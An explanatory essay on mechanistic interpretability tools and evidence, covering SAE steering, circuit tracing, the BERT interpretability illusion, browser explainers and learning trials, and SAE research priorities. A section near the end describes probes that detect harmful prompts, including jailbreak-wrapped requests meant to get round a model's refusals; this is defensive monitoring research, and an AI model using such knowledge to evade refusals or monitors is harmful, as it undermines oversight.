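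Even within that range, the features had effects one would not expect from their labels. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and age bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9 per cent. The researchers noted that they had chosen features by the text that activated them, and that a feature's effects need not match that text.

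Steering with either of two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, reduced bias scores in all nine categories tested. But in a preliminary comparison, ordinary prompting was about as effective and as well targeted as steering. The researchers tested 29 features out of millions and estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, so these figures are rough.

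Visitors to Neuronpedia can now run similar experiments with its steering tool. The site's *Steering* page compares the tool to Golden Gate Claude and explains how to search for a feature, set its strength with a slider and generate text. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an outside attempt to recreate the Golden Gate Claude demo with an open model and published SAEs, which proved harder than Anthropic's example suggests. The best steering strength was about half the size of the layer's typical activation, and only a narrow range of strengths worked across prompts. Steering several Eiffel Tower features together worked only slightly better than steering one.

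### Tracing a circuit on one prompt

A dashboard shows one feature at a time, but most behaviour depends on many features in different layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced a method for drawing the connections between features. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, then built circuit-tracer, an open library that applies the method to open models. Anthropic released it in May 2025 with an interface on Neuronpedia for people who don't write code.

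The library's standard example is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Hanna and colleagues investigated this in five steps.

**Replacing the MLPs.** An MLP is non-linear, so the effect of one input on its output depends on all the others. This makes it hard to say how much an early feature contributed to a later one. The library therefore uses a transcoder, which has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target. It reads the input to an MLP, x, and tries to produce the MLP's output, so its reconstruction error is

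‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²

where ŷ is the decoder's output. For the Dallas prompt, Hanna and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million features in total. In this version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce goes into an error node, so that the totals still match the original model on this prompt.

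**Computing direct effects.** The library runs the prompt once and then holds fixed the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream. Each feature's input, before its activation function, is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. If a is the activation of the earlier feature, d the direction it writes, e the direction the later feature reads, and J the fixed route between them, the contribution is

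effect = a × (e · J d)

For example, if a is 3 and the product in brackets is 0.2, the earlier feature adds 0.6 to the later one's input. If that input totals 2, the earlier feature supplies 30 per cent of it. The library can calculate every contribution to one target in a single backward pass, the kind of calculation that training uses to adjust weights. It starts from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

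The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, active features, error nodes and possible outputs, and its edges are the direct effects between them.

The full graph is too dense to read, so the library prunes the nodes and edges with the least influence. Users choose how much influence to keep. In the paper's sample code, the remaining nodes account for 80 per cent of total node influence, and the remaining edges for 95 per cent of total edge influence.

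**Labelling and grouping.** A person then opens the dashboards of the remaining features, labels them and combines similar ones into supernodes. A version of the Dallas graph saved on Neuronpedia has 19 features in five supernodes. Six of the features, from layers 4 to 20, form the "Texas" supernode at the position of "Dallas". The other four supernodes cover "capital", "state", prepositions before place names, and saying the name of a capital city. The Texas supernode lies between "Dallas" and "Austin", which fits the two-step explanation.

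The graph is still a hypothesis, partly because someone grouped its features by hand. To test it, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph for a prompt about Oakland and found a group of California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value, which presumably means their value on the Oakland prompt. They did this only in layers 16 to 21.

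Before the intervention, "Austin" had a probability of 44.1 per cent, far more than any other token. Afterwards, "Sacramento" led with 30.3 per cent, followed by "San" with 11.2 per cent and "Austin" with 8.7 per cent. This is strong evidence that these features can determine which state's capital the model names, but weaker evidence that they alone normally determine it. A transcoder feature can't be negative in an ordinary run, so multiplying its activation by −4 puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself. The intervention also changed two groups of features at once, so the result doesn't show what removing the Texas features alone would do.

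### What the graph leaves out

An error node affects later nodes, but the graph does not show where the error came from. If error nodes supply 40 per cent of the input to an important feature, that 40 per cent is unexplained. The share varies with the prompt, the model and the transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues proposed a replacement score, which estimates how much of the influence from input to output travels through features instead of errors. Readers need that score to judge a graph, because a graph can look tidy even if the transcoders worked badly on the prompt. Pruning then removes nodes from the graph, and at the sample setting these held about a fifth of the influence.

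A larger gap is that the library holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas". Where a head attends may be the most interesting part of the computation. In an induction head, for example, most of the mechanism is finding the right earlier token.

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has partly filled this gap by replacing the attention layers with sparse, more readable components as well. According to Lin and colleagues, Neuronpedia has offered these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, since April 2026. Visitors can click on an attention node and see which pairs of features caused it to attend from one position to another.

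Each graph also covers only one prompt. Hanna and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into one account of how a model does a task, and that labelling and grouping still take a lot of manual work. According to Knowledge Atlas, a set of reading notes on Anthropic's papers, only about 25 per cent of prompts gave a satisfying insight. The examples on websites and in papers come mostly from that minority. Anthropic was fairly cautious about this when it released the library. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

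### What other groups reproduced

Without Claude's weights, other groups can only check whether the method gives similar results on open models. Hanna and colleagues reproduced two of Anthropic's findings on Gemma 2 2B, the Dallas example and one about language. In the language example, the model normally continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in Spanish, but it continued in English when they reversed the features for Spanish. But their work is only partly independent, because it came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and two of the four authors were Anthropic researchers.

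Google DeepMind's results are more independent, because McDougall and colleagues trained their own transcoders for Gemma 3. They generally agreed with Anthropic that cross-layer transcoders give simpler graphs than separate transcoders for each layer, though the chart they published covers one prompt. They also improved both kinds of transcoder by adding a direct linear path from input to output, which leaves the features to represent the non-linear part.

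Transcoders had earlier compared favourably with SAEs on GPT-2 small, but they did worse than SAEs on the MLPs of Gemma 2 when Google DeepMind built the first Gemma Scope. A method that works on GPT-2 small, the model used in most tutorials, may need retesting on a newer one.

EleutherAI wrote a separate open implementation of circuit tracing around the same time as circuit-tracer. Lin (2025) reports in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that EleutherAI joined Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and Decode Research in August 2025 in publishing a joint review of the method, along with open cross-layer transcoders and a video tutorial. Researchers at Meta later trained another type of transcoder, which circuit-tracer now supports. This work shows that other groups can run the method and get recognisable results, but repeating the same examples does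 little to show whether its explanations are complete.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Every step that relies on a dashboard, including labelling a graph, assumes that a feature's strongest examples reveal its meaning. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of this assumption on BERT, an older language model from Google, and found that it often failed.

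The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer followed a different pattern in each collection of text. Among questions from Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had used only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and confidently given the neuron the wrong label.

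To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues took 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, novels and two sets of Wikipedia text. They used BERT to represent each sentence as 768 numbers, one per neuron. Then they chose neurons at random and found the ten sentences that activated each one most. They did the same for random directions, which mix all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions, and used sets of ten random sentences as a baseline.

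Two people looked at each set and noted any pattern they found. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
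| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The second row is the most worrying because a random direction has no special role in the model, yet its top examples looked as meaningful as a neuron's. The patterns also changed with the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. First, the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the furthest sentences in any direction differ between collections. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region. If questions about songs form a cluster near the edge, many directions that point roughly that way will have those questions as their top examples. Third, people see patterns that aren't there, and some annotators did so much more readily than others. A few unusual sentences supplied many of the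 top examples in the Quora collection, but the illusion remained when the researchers removed them.

Some directions had a more general meaning. The researchers counted how often particular words appeared as a neuron's activation rose. For about 2 per cent of the pairs of neurons and words, the count rose or fell steadily in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. Within any one collection, the figure was between 23 and 30 per cent, so most of these relationships did not hold across all four.

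The experiment used 25 neurons, one layer and a single vector for each sentence, and it came before SAEs for language models. SAE features may suffer less from the problem, because training selects directions that are active on only a few inputs. They aren't immune, though. Researchers have since trained SAEs on networks with random weights and found features that looked interpretable.

### Checking a feature before trusting its label

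One remedy is to look at examples from the whole range of a feature's activation, as the curve detector article did with its display of image crops. For some units, negative values are meaningful too. In the Python model that Lin and colleagues added to Neuronpedia, one neuron's highest values came on the keyword `for` and its lowest on the function `sorted`. An ordinary dashboard would have shown only one end of this range, so they built one that shows both and labels them separately.

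Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on several datasets. The choice of dataset matters even when a site uses only one. Willison noticed that OpenAI's 2024 SAE viewer showed examples from the Pile, a public text collection, instead of OpenAI's own training data. The top examples for one feature were about God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and passing information to the Admiralty. They may share an abstract idea, such as reporting to an authority, or nothing, and more examples from the same collection might not show which. Lin and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their Python model, whose top examples made no sense until the researchers removed comments and names containing words the model had never seen in training.

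Visitors can also test a feature on their own text. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* warns that the examples that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading, and calls live testing crucial to checking whether a researcher has understood the feature. For a feature labelled "Texas", a visitor could try a passage about the state that never names it, a passage about Oklahoma, and a sentence about a man called Austin. This takes a minute or two. The visitor should write down the expected result first, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards.

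Steering the feature is a stronger test of its label, ideally on prompts that weren't used to choose the label. A change in output is better evidence if steering random features at the same strength doesn't produce it, and if the experimenter also measures effects on unrelated subjects, as Anthropic did with its bias features.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust some of these experiments. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that replacing the activation along a chosen direction can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use, which creates an illusion of its own. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition of an illusion would also reject intuitively right explanations, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov's group had trained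 and evaluated the method.

Visitors to Neuronpedia can steer only the models that the site runs live. For other models, they have to judge a feature from saved examples or download the model and run tests themselves.

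## Browser explainers for the public and what people learn from them

Neuronpedia requires no code, but visitors need to know what a feature is to get much out of it. Browser explainers are for people who use chatbots but have never seen what happens between the prompt and the reply. Researchers have tested several of these explainers in randomised trials, so the evidence about learning is better than it is for the courses, where it comes mostly from participants' self-ratings.

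### What a visitor can do in Transformer Explainer

The most widely used of these pages is Transformer Explainer, made at Georgia Tech. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported more than 490,000 users in over 200 countries. At the end of March, Georgia Tech (2026) put the number at more than 563,000, of whom 150,000 came in the first three months. These figures don't show how long users stayed.

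On the first visit, the page downloads GPT-2 small and runs it in the visitor's browser. The visitor types some text and clicks a button to generate the next token. Coloured bands show the tokens' vectors passing through attention and the MLP to a list of candidate tokens with their probabilities. The bands widen where the vectors have more entries, so visitors can see the MLP expand the vectors and then shrink them. To avoid clutter, the page displays one layer and one head at a time. Clicking on attention opens a step-by-step animation of its arithmetic. A guide of 20 short pages explains each part and highlights it on the screen.

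The final step has sliders. Chatbot software usually picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature changes those probabilities first. If z is a token's logit and T the temperature, its probability is

p = e^(z/T) / (the sum of e^(z/T) over all candidate tokens)

If the top candidate's logit is 1 higher than the runner-up's, the top candidate is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and only 1.6 times as likely at 2. The ranking stays the same. Two other controls discard unlikely candidates before one is sampled. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p.

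Cho and colleagues wanted visitors to see that temperature only sharpens or flattens the distribution, though people often describe it as a creativity setting. One participant in their trial, who found the sliders the most helpful part, still wrote about choosing "how much creativity I want it to have".

Visitors can see where a head attends in their own sentence, but they can't change anything inside the model, such as removing the head to check whether the prediction changes. The page is therefore much more useful for learning what the parts of a transformer do in general than for finding out which of them produced a particular answer.

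### Model size, live input and guidance

Ideally, an explainer would run a large model on the visitor's own text and explain whatever resulted. It is hard to do all of this at once. A browser can run GPT-2 small, but not a model as large as those behind current chatbots.

Other pages don't accept live input. LLM Visualization, by Brendan Bycroft, draws every matrix multiplication of a tiny GPT in three dimensions, and visitors can zoom in on any one. The prompt is fixed, so the walkthrough can be very detailed. Cho and colleagues think it may overwhelm beginners because it presents the mathematics without a simpler overview, though they were describing a rival to their own tool. AnimatedLLM replays recorded runs of several open models. This removes the limit on model size, but visitors can't run anything themselves.

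The Patchscopes explorable, which Google researchers published in 2024, is closer to interpretability research. Patchscopes extends activation patching. The experimenter copies an activation into a second prompt, which is written so that the model's continuation reveals what the activation contains. Lincroft and colleagues describe the page as a tour of three case studies, which cover how a model works out what a name refers to, how it retrieves a fact about that thing, and how a patch can correct a failed chain of reasoning. Readers can operate the diagrams, but the makers chose the prompts and patches in advance.

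PatchLens, which Lincroft and colleagues at Northeastern University described in November 2026, runs its models on NDIF, the shared research service. Visitors can choose anything from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which has 126 layers. A prompt produces a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the word the logit lens ranks highest there, and clicking the cell lists the top ten.

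To patch an activation, the visitor drags a cell from one prompt's grid to the same layer in another prompt's grid. In the main example, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", "France" ranks first and "Paris" third in the layer 20 cell for "Tower". When the visitor drops that cell onto the grid for "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". This shows that the activation can change this answer, but not that the information is stored only there.

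PatchLens depends on NDIF staying online. Letting visitors type their own prompts also makes it harder to guide them. The logit lens works best when the answer is a single predictable token. If a prompt ends at the end of a sentence, the grid fills with punctuation, and if the answer spans several tokens, the visitor sees a fragment of a word. A patch that changes nothing can inform a researcher, but a beginner can't tell it from a badly chosen prompt or a broken website. The developers therefore wrote nine lessons for the tutorial in their trial, with 18 prompts they had checked in advance, and let visitors type their own at any point.

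### Transformer Explainer against a blog post and a video

Cho and colleagues compared their tool with a popular illustrated blog post about GPT-2 and a video series by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, which had more than 7.5 million views. They cut irrelevant material from the post and the videos so that all three resources covered the same topics. The 90 participants, recruited online and paid, had said they were interested in generative AI but knew little about it. Each spent up to 45 minutes with one of the resources and then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions, such as why a transformer has several attention heads.

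Transformer Explainer's users answered 73.3 per cent of the questions correctly, about five out of seven. They did significantly better than the blog readers and the video viewers (p = 0.021 for each comparison). Cho and colleagues did not state an effect size, and they used one-sided tests, which means they looked only for an advantage for their own tool. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

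The study started with 128 people and excluded 38. Some had failed simple questions about the resource they were supposed to study, and others had rushed the quiz or spent five minutes or less on the material. Excluding inattentive participants is sensible in an online study, but each group answered different check questions, so the filter may have been stricter for some groups than for others. The remaining groups may therefore have been less alike than random assignment would have made them.

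Results on individual topics fit the idea that interaction helped. The tool's users scored higher than the video viewers on the overall architecture, and higher than the blog readers on how the model turns its output into probabilities. The tool's users did comparatively badly on the MLP, the only topic without its own interactive display. But each topic had only one or two questions, so a single badly worded question could produce this pattern.

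The video viewers rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored no better on the quiz than the blog readers. One viewer gave a rating of 4 out of 5 but said, "When I got to the quiz, I didn't really remember the details." Cho and colleagues suggest that this may be "illusory understanding", in which a smooth explanation makes people feel they have learned more than they have. They also suggest that experimenting with a live model helps people notice what they don't understand. Their trial didn't test this directly, because it didn't separate the effect of experimenting from the effects of the tool's other features.

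### Four explorables against plain text

A larger trial better isolated the effect of interactivity and found less benefit. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) tested 605 people on four of Google's explorables, which covered language models, fairness, diversity, and the assumptions built into datasets. They gave each participant one topic and either the interactive page, a PDF of the tutorial without its interactive parts, or no tutorial. Each of the twelve groups had about 50 people.

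The language-model page lets readers hide a word in a sentence, see what a model would put in the gap, and watch the suggestions change as they edit the words around it. Before and after the tutorial, participants took a test on applying such knowledge, not on how a transformer works. They read scenarios based on real incidents, such as a company sorting job applications with a system trained on ten years of past ones, and had to identify the problem and choose suitable remedies.

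To compare the three formats fairly, Zhao and colleagues used a regression that allows for each person's first score:

score after = b₀ + b₁ × score before + b₂ × PDF + b₃ × no tutorial

"PDF" equals 1 for people who read the PDF and 0 for everyone else, and "no tutorial" is coded the same way, so b₂ and b₃ are the gaps between those groups and the people who used the interactive page. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was −0.01 for the PDF and −0.04 for no tutorial, each with a standard error of 0.03, and neither was statistically significant. The 95 per cent interval for the PDF runs from about −0.07 to 0.05, so a large benefit from the interactive page is unlikely, though it might have been up to 7 points out of 100 better than the PDF, or 5 points worse.

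Zhao and colleagues nevertheless concluded that interactive simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy", mainly because users' scores rose significantly on three of the four topics. That comparison doesn't account for how much scores would have risen without the simulations. On the dataset topic, the average score rose from 0.53 to 0.67 with the interactive page, but also from 0.46 to 0.58 with no tutorial. Practice or easier questions could therefore account for most of the gain.

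The only significant difference between the formats was on questions about topics people had not been assigned. People with no tutorial scored 0.14 lower on these than people who had used an interactive page, after adjusting for how well they did on their own topic. PDF readers did not differ significantly from the interactive group. Some teaching was probably better than none, but there is no good evidence that making it interactive helped, and people who clicked more didn't consistently improve more.

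Scores on the language-model topic fell somewhat in all three conditions, even among people who had no tutorial. The second test used new scenarios, and the simplest explanation is that they were harder. Zhao and colleagues instead suggest that language models are harder to learn about than fairness or diversity because they are probabilistic and less intuitive.

People who used the interactive language-model page still became more confident in their AI literacy, with their average self-rating rising by 0.21, from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5. The increase could reflect real improvement, because most of the rating scale covered broader abilities, such as using AI applications in everyday life, which people could improve at without doing better on the scenarios. PDF readers' ratings rose nearly as much, by 0.15, so any overconfidence was not limited to interactive pages.

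### Letting non-experts change a model's internals

None of the tools in these two trials let people intervene on a model's activations. Lincroft and colleagues began to study this in the workshop where thirteen philosophy graduate students used the logit lens in a notebook. Afterwards, some students felt more able to explain how a language model produces text, while others, who had been the most confident at the start, felt less able. One of the latter, who had a computer science background, reported understanding "a lot less" than before.

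Lincroft and colleagues regard this as a healthy correction, because the same students were making competent observations about the model. They may be right, but they didn't test the students' knowledge, and some of the loss may have been confusion. Ten of the thirteen students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, which the notebook used to present its results. The students also had trouble judging the method. Some said they trusted the logit lens because of conversations with the instructors rather than anything in its output, and someone who finds a similar tool online has no instructor to ask.

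Several students asked, unprompted, for a way to test whether the model used the information that the logit lens revealed, so PatchLens offers activation patching as well as the logit lens.

In the trial that followed, Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned people without a background in AI to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer. Participants then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. One question concerned a model that writes it is "99% sure" the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. The right answer was that the model generates the percentage in the same way as the rest of the sentence, so the percentage is not a reliable indicator of accuracy. The results for the 61 participants in the final analysis were as follows.

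| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average rating of own understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Different prompts written from scratch | 78 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 9% | 45% |
| Mentioned difficulty operating the page | 34% | 10% |

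The difference in scores between Transformer Explainer and PatchLens is inconclusive. The 95 per cent interval runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference below 2.20 questions. Transformer Explainer may have taught more than PatchLens and is unlikely to have taught much less.

Part of the gap may come from the test and the sample. The answers to one question all mentioned the model's weights, a term the PatchLens lessons never use, and leaving that question out reduces the gap from 1.22 questions to 0.91. Including six people the researchers had excluded reduces it to 0.54. The Transformer Explainer group had also been more interested in learning about AI from the start. The group still scored higher in every version of the analysis.

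PatchLens users rated themselves slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users but scored lower, though the difference in ratings could easily be chance. To compare ratings with scores, Lincroft and colleagues converted the ratings to percentages. On this scale, PatchLens users overrated themselves on six of the nine learning objectives and Transformer Explainer users on one. The conversion arbitrarily treats a rating of 3 out of 5 as 50 per cent, and fifteen people gave the same rating for every objective. In both groups, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher. Still, these results do not support the idea that working directly with a model's internals makes people better at judging what they know.

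The clearest difference between Transformer Explainer and PatchLens users was in the prompts they tried. Transformer Explainer users ran 27 prompts of their own, 26 of which only added words to the default sentence. This is partly because Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already processed, while PatchLens has nothing to display until the visitor runs a prompt.

PatchLens users often kept the form of a lesson's prompt and changed its content. In one lesson, users claimed to have already told the model their favourite colour and then saw how it completed "My favorite color is". The lesson was meant to show that a model has no access to earlier conversations unless they are in the prompt. Participants tried the same thing with a favourite pet and a mother's name. Another lesson used false sums to show that a model may continue a pattern even when the pattern contradicts the facts.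 One participant adapted this lesson, writing that cats are made up of small mice and then having the model complete a sentence about what dogs are made up of.

That participant had run a small experiment by taking an idea about how models use examples and trying it on a new case. The workshop students had found it difficult to design experiments, and giving people a format to copy seems to be an easy way to help them start. But the lessons supplied the question each time, so the trial doesn't show whether people could think of a good one themselves. Not everyone managed to use the main research technique, either. One participant spent a long time dragging cells between prompts and doubted that it had ever worked.

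### After the session

All three trials tested people straight after a single session, so they provide no evidence about what anyone remembered later. The trials of Transformer Explainer and PatchLens also had no knowledge test beforehand, so although random assignment allows a comparison between groups, they don't show how much anyone learned. The 73.3 per cent score for Transformer Explainer includes answers that participants already knew or guessed, and 30 per cent of the people in that trial came from computer science or information technology.

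In both of those trials, developers tested their own tools, chose the learning objectives and wrote the questions. The trial of the four explorables was more independent, although one of its four authors worked at Google, which made the explorables. The PatchLens result is more believable because it disappointed the people who ran the trial. A rival tool scored at least as well, even though they had written both the lessons and the test.

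Georgia Tech's developers hope that people who understand next-token prediction will be less inclined to take a chatbot's answers as absolute. Their trial didn't measure this, and Lincroft and colleagues cite studies with conflicting results. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave people a short lesson on how a language model works and where it fails. The lesson did not make them less likely to accept ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, and it made them more likely to ignore the right ones. In another study, a two-hour workshop improved students' judgement of a chatbot's responses. A longer session that includes practice with a chatbot may work better than an explanation alone, but the two studies differed in too many ways to be sure.

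The trials also provide little evidence about future researchers. The participants were paid volunteers, and the PatchLens trial excluded anyone with formal training in AI. Cho and colleagues report that undergraduate and graduate courses at leading universities use Transformer Explainer. This is a plausible route into the field, but they have no figures on what those students did next.

### Explorables made by AI

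Good explainers take a long time to make by hand. *Distill* articles did, and Transformer Explainer went through more than a year of revisions. AI models can now write an interactive page from a short description, so it is becoming more important to find out which pages are good.

*Evaluating Interactivity* (Wang, Wang and Wen, 2026) presents EE-Eval, an automatic scoring system, and applies it to 2,497 AI-generated explorables about 127 computer science concepts. Six models generated the pages, including GPT-5 Mini and one with only half a billion parameters. All six were far weaker than the best models available by the end of 2026.

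EE-Eval describes each page as a finite-state machine, a list of the states that the page can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. A page about sorting, for example, might move from "waiting" to "comparing two items" when the reader clicks a button, and eventually to "finished". A language model reads the page's code and writes out this structure. The software then compares it with an ideal version for the same concept. Experts wrote a few of the ideal versions, and a language model produced the rest for people to check. The total is

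score = 0.4 × structure + 0.4 × meaning + 0.2 × exact match

The structure part compares features such as the number of states. If the ideal page has six states and the generated one has four, that component is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. The meaning part compares the wording of states, actions and events. The last part is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

Six people with training in computer science rated a sample of 166 pages, with two raters per page. In a sample with the usual mixture of pages, EE-Eval's scores correlated at 0.728 with the ratings for interactivity, compared with 0.530 for a model that judged screenshots. But its scores also correlated at 0.690 with the ratings for visual quality, which EE-Eval doesn't examine. The better models probably made pages that were better in every respect, so the high correlation with interactivity doesn't show that EE-Eval measures interactivity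 in particular.

Wang and colleagues also built a sample to separate these qualities, with pages such as those that looked good but had weak interaction. In that sample, the correlation with interactivity fell to 0.210, which was not statistically significant. The screenshot judge did worse, at −0.019, but neither method would help much in finding attractive pages with weak interaction.

EE-Eval doesn't check whether a page is correct or whether anyone learns from it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Errors could be especially persuasive in an explorable because readers see the evidence for themselves. For example, an AI-generated page about temperature might multiply the logits by T instead of dividing them. It would have the same slider, bars and states as a correct page, so it could get the same score. Readers who moved the slider up would see the model become more predictable and wrongly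 conclude that a higher temperature has that effect.

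## Which ideas, models and literatures the tools favoured

People who enter a field through its tools see only the examples in the notebooks, the models that load easily and the papers on the reading lists. Induction heads and SAEs appeared in nearly every kind of tool. Induction heads remain a standard result, while some of the labs that invested most in SAEs now expect much less of them. Many newcomers also learned little about academic research on language models that predated everything on their reading lists by several years.

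### Induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated pattern, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. When a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, a head in an earlier layer has already recorded at B's position that A came before it. The induction head finds that record and raises B's score as the next token.

If xₜ is the token at the current position t, the induction head attends to an earlier position s for which

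xₛ₋₁ = xₜ

and raises the score of xₛ. In the sequence A B C D A, t is 5 and s is 2. The rule depends only on whether two tokens match, so it works on random sequences that a table of common word pairs could not predict. It needs two layers because B's position holds no information about A until a head has moved it there.

Anthropic published its main report on induction heads in March 2022. Researchers had already catalogued single heads with predictable behaviour. *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), credits the report with going further by explaining how pairs of heads interact. TransformerLens then used induction heads in its main demonstration, ARENA built an exercise around them, and Wang and colleagues found them in the indirect-object circuit.

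According to Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery also had an effect outside interpretability by leading to better state space models, such as H3. State space models are an alternative to the transformer, and they carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every token.

Induction heads are unusually easy to teach, because a learner can find them in GPT-2 small with a few lines of code and a test that has a clear right answer. But some researchers want "mechanistic" to mean a complete causal path from input to output, and Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads would not meet that standard, because a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to B to predicting it.

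### How SAEs became a priority

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* made sparse autoencoders popular in 2023. About a year later, Saphra and Wiegreffe listed 11 follow-ups from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and others. They wrote that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for the rest of the community.

Researchers often judged a new SAE by how closely it reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. This measure is easy to compute but is weak evidence of whether the features are real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in artificial data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

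Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team wrote that it had found designs with lower reconstruction error but could not tell what the improvement meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent news, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable.

### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already be useful for something. They tested SAEs on detecting prompts in which the user wants to do harm.

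The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations. It computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the whole activation vector, and training sets w and b. The team compared this with a probe that could use only k of an SAE's features:

score = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₖfₖ + c

The team expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts because, with so few inputs, it should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

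The training set had 4,046 prompts for Gemma 2 9B. Some were harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's refusals. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The team tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

The linear probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, contrary to the team's prediction. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

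The SAEs also lost some relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, performance fell by 0.002 on ordinary test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was for question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team then cleaned the data, which presumably improved the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

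Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached similar conclusions on a much wider range of datasets. They also found that simpler methods could detect accidental patterns of this kind. They had wanted SAEs to win, but in a post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative. They note in the paper that earlier successes each came from a detailed study of a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour.

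These two negative results are not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But Smith and colleagues also cite disappointing results from other groups on steering, removing knowledge from models and detecting deception. They stopped prioritising basic research on SAEs and speculated that the field had invested too much in them, though they did not call them useless.

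### What the defenders replied

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the probing experiment did not test the main claims about SAEs, because even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce a better classifier. In his view, the experiment tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and this idea could be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs. Marks added that when a method from outside interpretability beats an SAE, people should lower their expectations of interpretability as a whole, so his defence of SAEs weakens the case for the wider field.

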